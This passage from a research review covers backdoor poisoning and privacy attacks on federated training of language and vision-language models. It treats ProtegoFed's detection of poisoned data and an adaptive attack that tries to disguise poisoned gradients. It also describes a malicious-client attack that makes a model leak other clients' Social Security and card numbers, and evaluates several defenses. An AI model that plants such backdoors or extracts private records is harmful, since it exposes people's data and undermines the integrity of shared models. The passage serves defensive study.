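| FreebaseQA, added sentence | 94.3 | 92.1 | 94.3 | 96.8 | 15.3 | 0 | 0 |
| CoQA, rare strings | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 1.4 | 0 |
| NQ, biblical style | 99.3 | 18.9 | 9.1 | 20.3 | 7.7 | 10.4 | 0 |

ProtegoFed reduced the success rate to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, while robust aggregation mostly had little effect. The last row is an exception that the researchers do not explain. On CoQA with the same trigger, the median also cut the rate to 22%, but the trimmed mean left it at 99.6%. The two rules usually behave alike, so some of these low figures may be due to chance.

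The server's step matters most when poison is spread unevenly across clients. In a test where some clients had more poisoned examples than clean ones, the clients found only about half of the poison by themselves, but nearly all of it with the server's help. The reported scores for this test imply that roughly half of the examples removed on NQ were clean. Accuracy barely fell, perhaps because enough data remained.

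ProtegoFed also reveals less than SABRE-FL, which requires an embedding of every image. With ProtegoFed, the server receives one average per client and doesn't need to compare the clients' model updates. In principle, a federation could therefore also use secure aggregation for the updates.

The defense needs most clients to have mainly clean data, and it fails when the same poison dominates at every client. It also does nothing about a client that skips the cleaning. When 40% of clients were malicious and sent false averages, honest clients still found at least 99% of their own poisoned examples, but the backdoor in the shared model worked 40% of the time. Adding FreqFed, a server-side defense, reduced that rate to zero.

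An attacker who knows about ProtegoFed might try to make poisoned gradients look clean. The researchers tested this by linking one trigger to four different outputs. ProtegoFed found only 62% of the poisoned examples, but the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time even without a defense. Because this disguise ruined the backdoor, the test does not show how ProtegoFed would perform against one that leaves the backdoor working.

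### From text to images

Both studies used only text models, so their relevance to vision-language models is an inference. The way shared poison adds up across clients does not depend on the type of data. If many clients collect captioned images from the same public source, a backdoor could accumulate in the same way, and robust aggregation would have no outlier to detect.

It is less clear whether ProtegoFed's cleaning would work. The trigger could be an object in the picture while the question stays ordinary. If the model still has to answer with one fixed sentence, many inputs still map to one output, and the gradients may reveal the poison. But thousands of different clean photos may also share the answer "yes" or "two", and the clustering might mistake these examples for poison. Detection may also be harder if clients train LoRA matrices in the image encoder, far from the last layer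 of the language model. In the text tests, gradients from the first layer exposed only 28% of the poisoned examples.

### Making a model reveal other clients' data

A model trained by federated learning can still memorize the clients' data. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) showed that one malicious client can make the model memorize far more of the records that client has never seen. The attack leaves the model's answers to other questions mostly unchanged, so neither clean accuracy nor attack success rate would reveal it.

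The experiment used three generative vision-language models, two versions of InstructBLIP and one of LLaVA. Ten clients, one of them malicious, each held 10,000 examples of images with questions and answers. They trained LoRA matrices for 50 rounds, and the server combined these by plain averaging. The attacker targeted 100 medical forms held by other clients. Each form contained a Social Security number, a credit card number or a phone number. The attacker knew the layout of the forms but not these numbers, and after training it could only query the shared model.

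The models leaked 1–9% of the numbers without an attack and 86–100% with the malicious client. In the same kind of federation, nine text models leaked 83–100%, while their scores on six standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

These figures are based on probabilities, not on numbers that the model actually wrote out. Al Mamun and colleagues use two thresholds, counting a secret as exposed if the model gives it a probability above 10% or above 50%. If the probability is $p$, the chance of seeing the secret at least once in $N$ answers is

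$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If each answer has a 10% chance of being right, ten answers would include the right number 65% of the time, but the attacker would not know which of the ten it was. At 50%, two answers would include it 75% of the time, and the attacker could soon recognize it because it would keep recurring. The paper's introduction reports 86% for vision-language models in federated learning, which may refer to the stricter threshold.

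Two features of the setup favor the attacker. The attacker queries the model with the patient's form, leaving out the secret number, so it must already have the rest of the record. Each client also made ten passes over its data in every round, or 500 in total, which makes it easier for a model to memorize a form. The low baseline shows that this repetition was not enough by itself, but the experiment does not show how well the attack would work with only a few passes.

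Al Mamun and colleagues tested defenses for federations only on GPT-2 Small, a text model with 124 million parameters:

| Defense | Stopped the attack? | Rejected honest clients? |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | No | Yes |
| FreqFed | No | No |
| MESAS, which applies several statistical tests to each update | Yes | Yes |
| AlignIns, which checks each update's direction against the overall direction | Yes | No |

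Multi-Krum kept the malicious update even when it selected only three of the ten updates. AlignIns looks promising, but it has not been tested on LoRA updates from a vision-language model or against an attacker who knows its rule. It also has to inspect individual updates, so a federation that uses secure aggregation to protect its clients' privacy could not use it, even though it was the only defense that worked cleanly against this privacy attack.

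Differential privacy addresses leakage more directly. It limits the influence of each example during training and adds noise. A parameter $\epsilon$ bounds how much any one example can affect the result, so a smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger protection. Al Mamun and colleagues tested differential privacy on GPT-2 Small without federation, using a single secret number. The model did not write out the number at any noise level. They then used a second method that ranks candidate numbers instead of prompting the model for one, and concluded that differential privacy as commonly used does not stop the attack.

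Their figures support the narrower conclusion that meaningful protection hid the number much better but greatly reduced the model's quality. The true number ranked first only when there was so little noise that $\epsilon$ was infinite, which means there was no formal guarantee. With $\epsilon = 10$, it ranked between 51st and 100th, but the model's validation loss was 4.81, compared with 0.71 with the least noise.

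The attack also worked in centralized training when the attacker could only contribute examples, exposing 83–90% of the secrets in vision-language models at the stricter threshold. Together with the results of Zhao and colleagues, this suggests that poisoned data collected by honest clients might also cause leaks in federated learning, but neither team tested this.

### Altered medical images

Altered images pose a different threat to medical models. *Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) examined CLIP-based models for medical images under four methods of federated training, including plain averaging and methods that keep some layers at each client. It used four standard techniques for making adversarial examples, which normally fool a trained model during use without changing its parameters.

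Some descriptions of the study suggest an effect on training as well. *Secure Yet Fragile*, Nussbaum's (2026) summary for Florida Atlantic University, reports that an attack on one participant could compromise the shared model and so affect the others. It quotes Ahmed Imteaj, one of the researchers, as saying that a vulnerability at one site can spread through collaborative training. That would be poisoning if a client trained on the altered images and sent the resulting update, but Nussbaum does not say whether this happened in the experiments and gives no measurements of such a spread. The clearer finding is that small changes to medical images substantially reduced the models' performance, and that existing defenses helped but left vulnerabilities. This is evidence of weakness when the models are used, which a hospital would face even if every client were honest.
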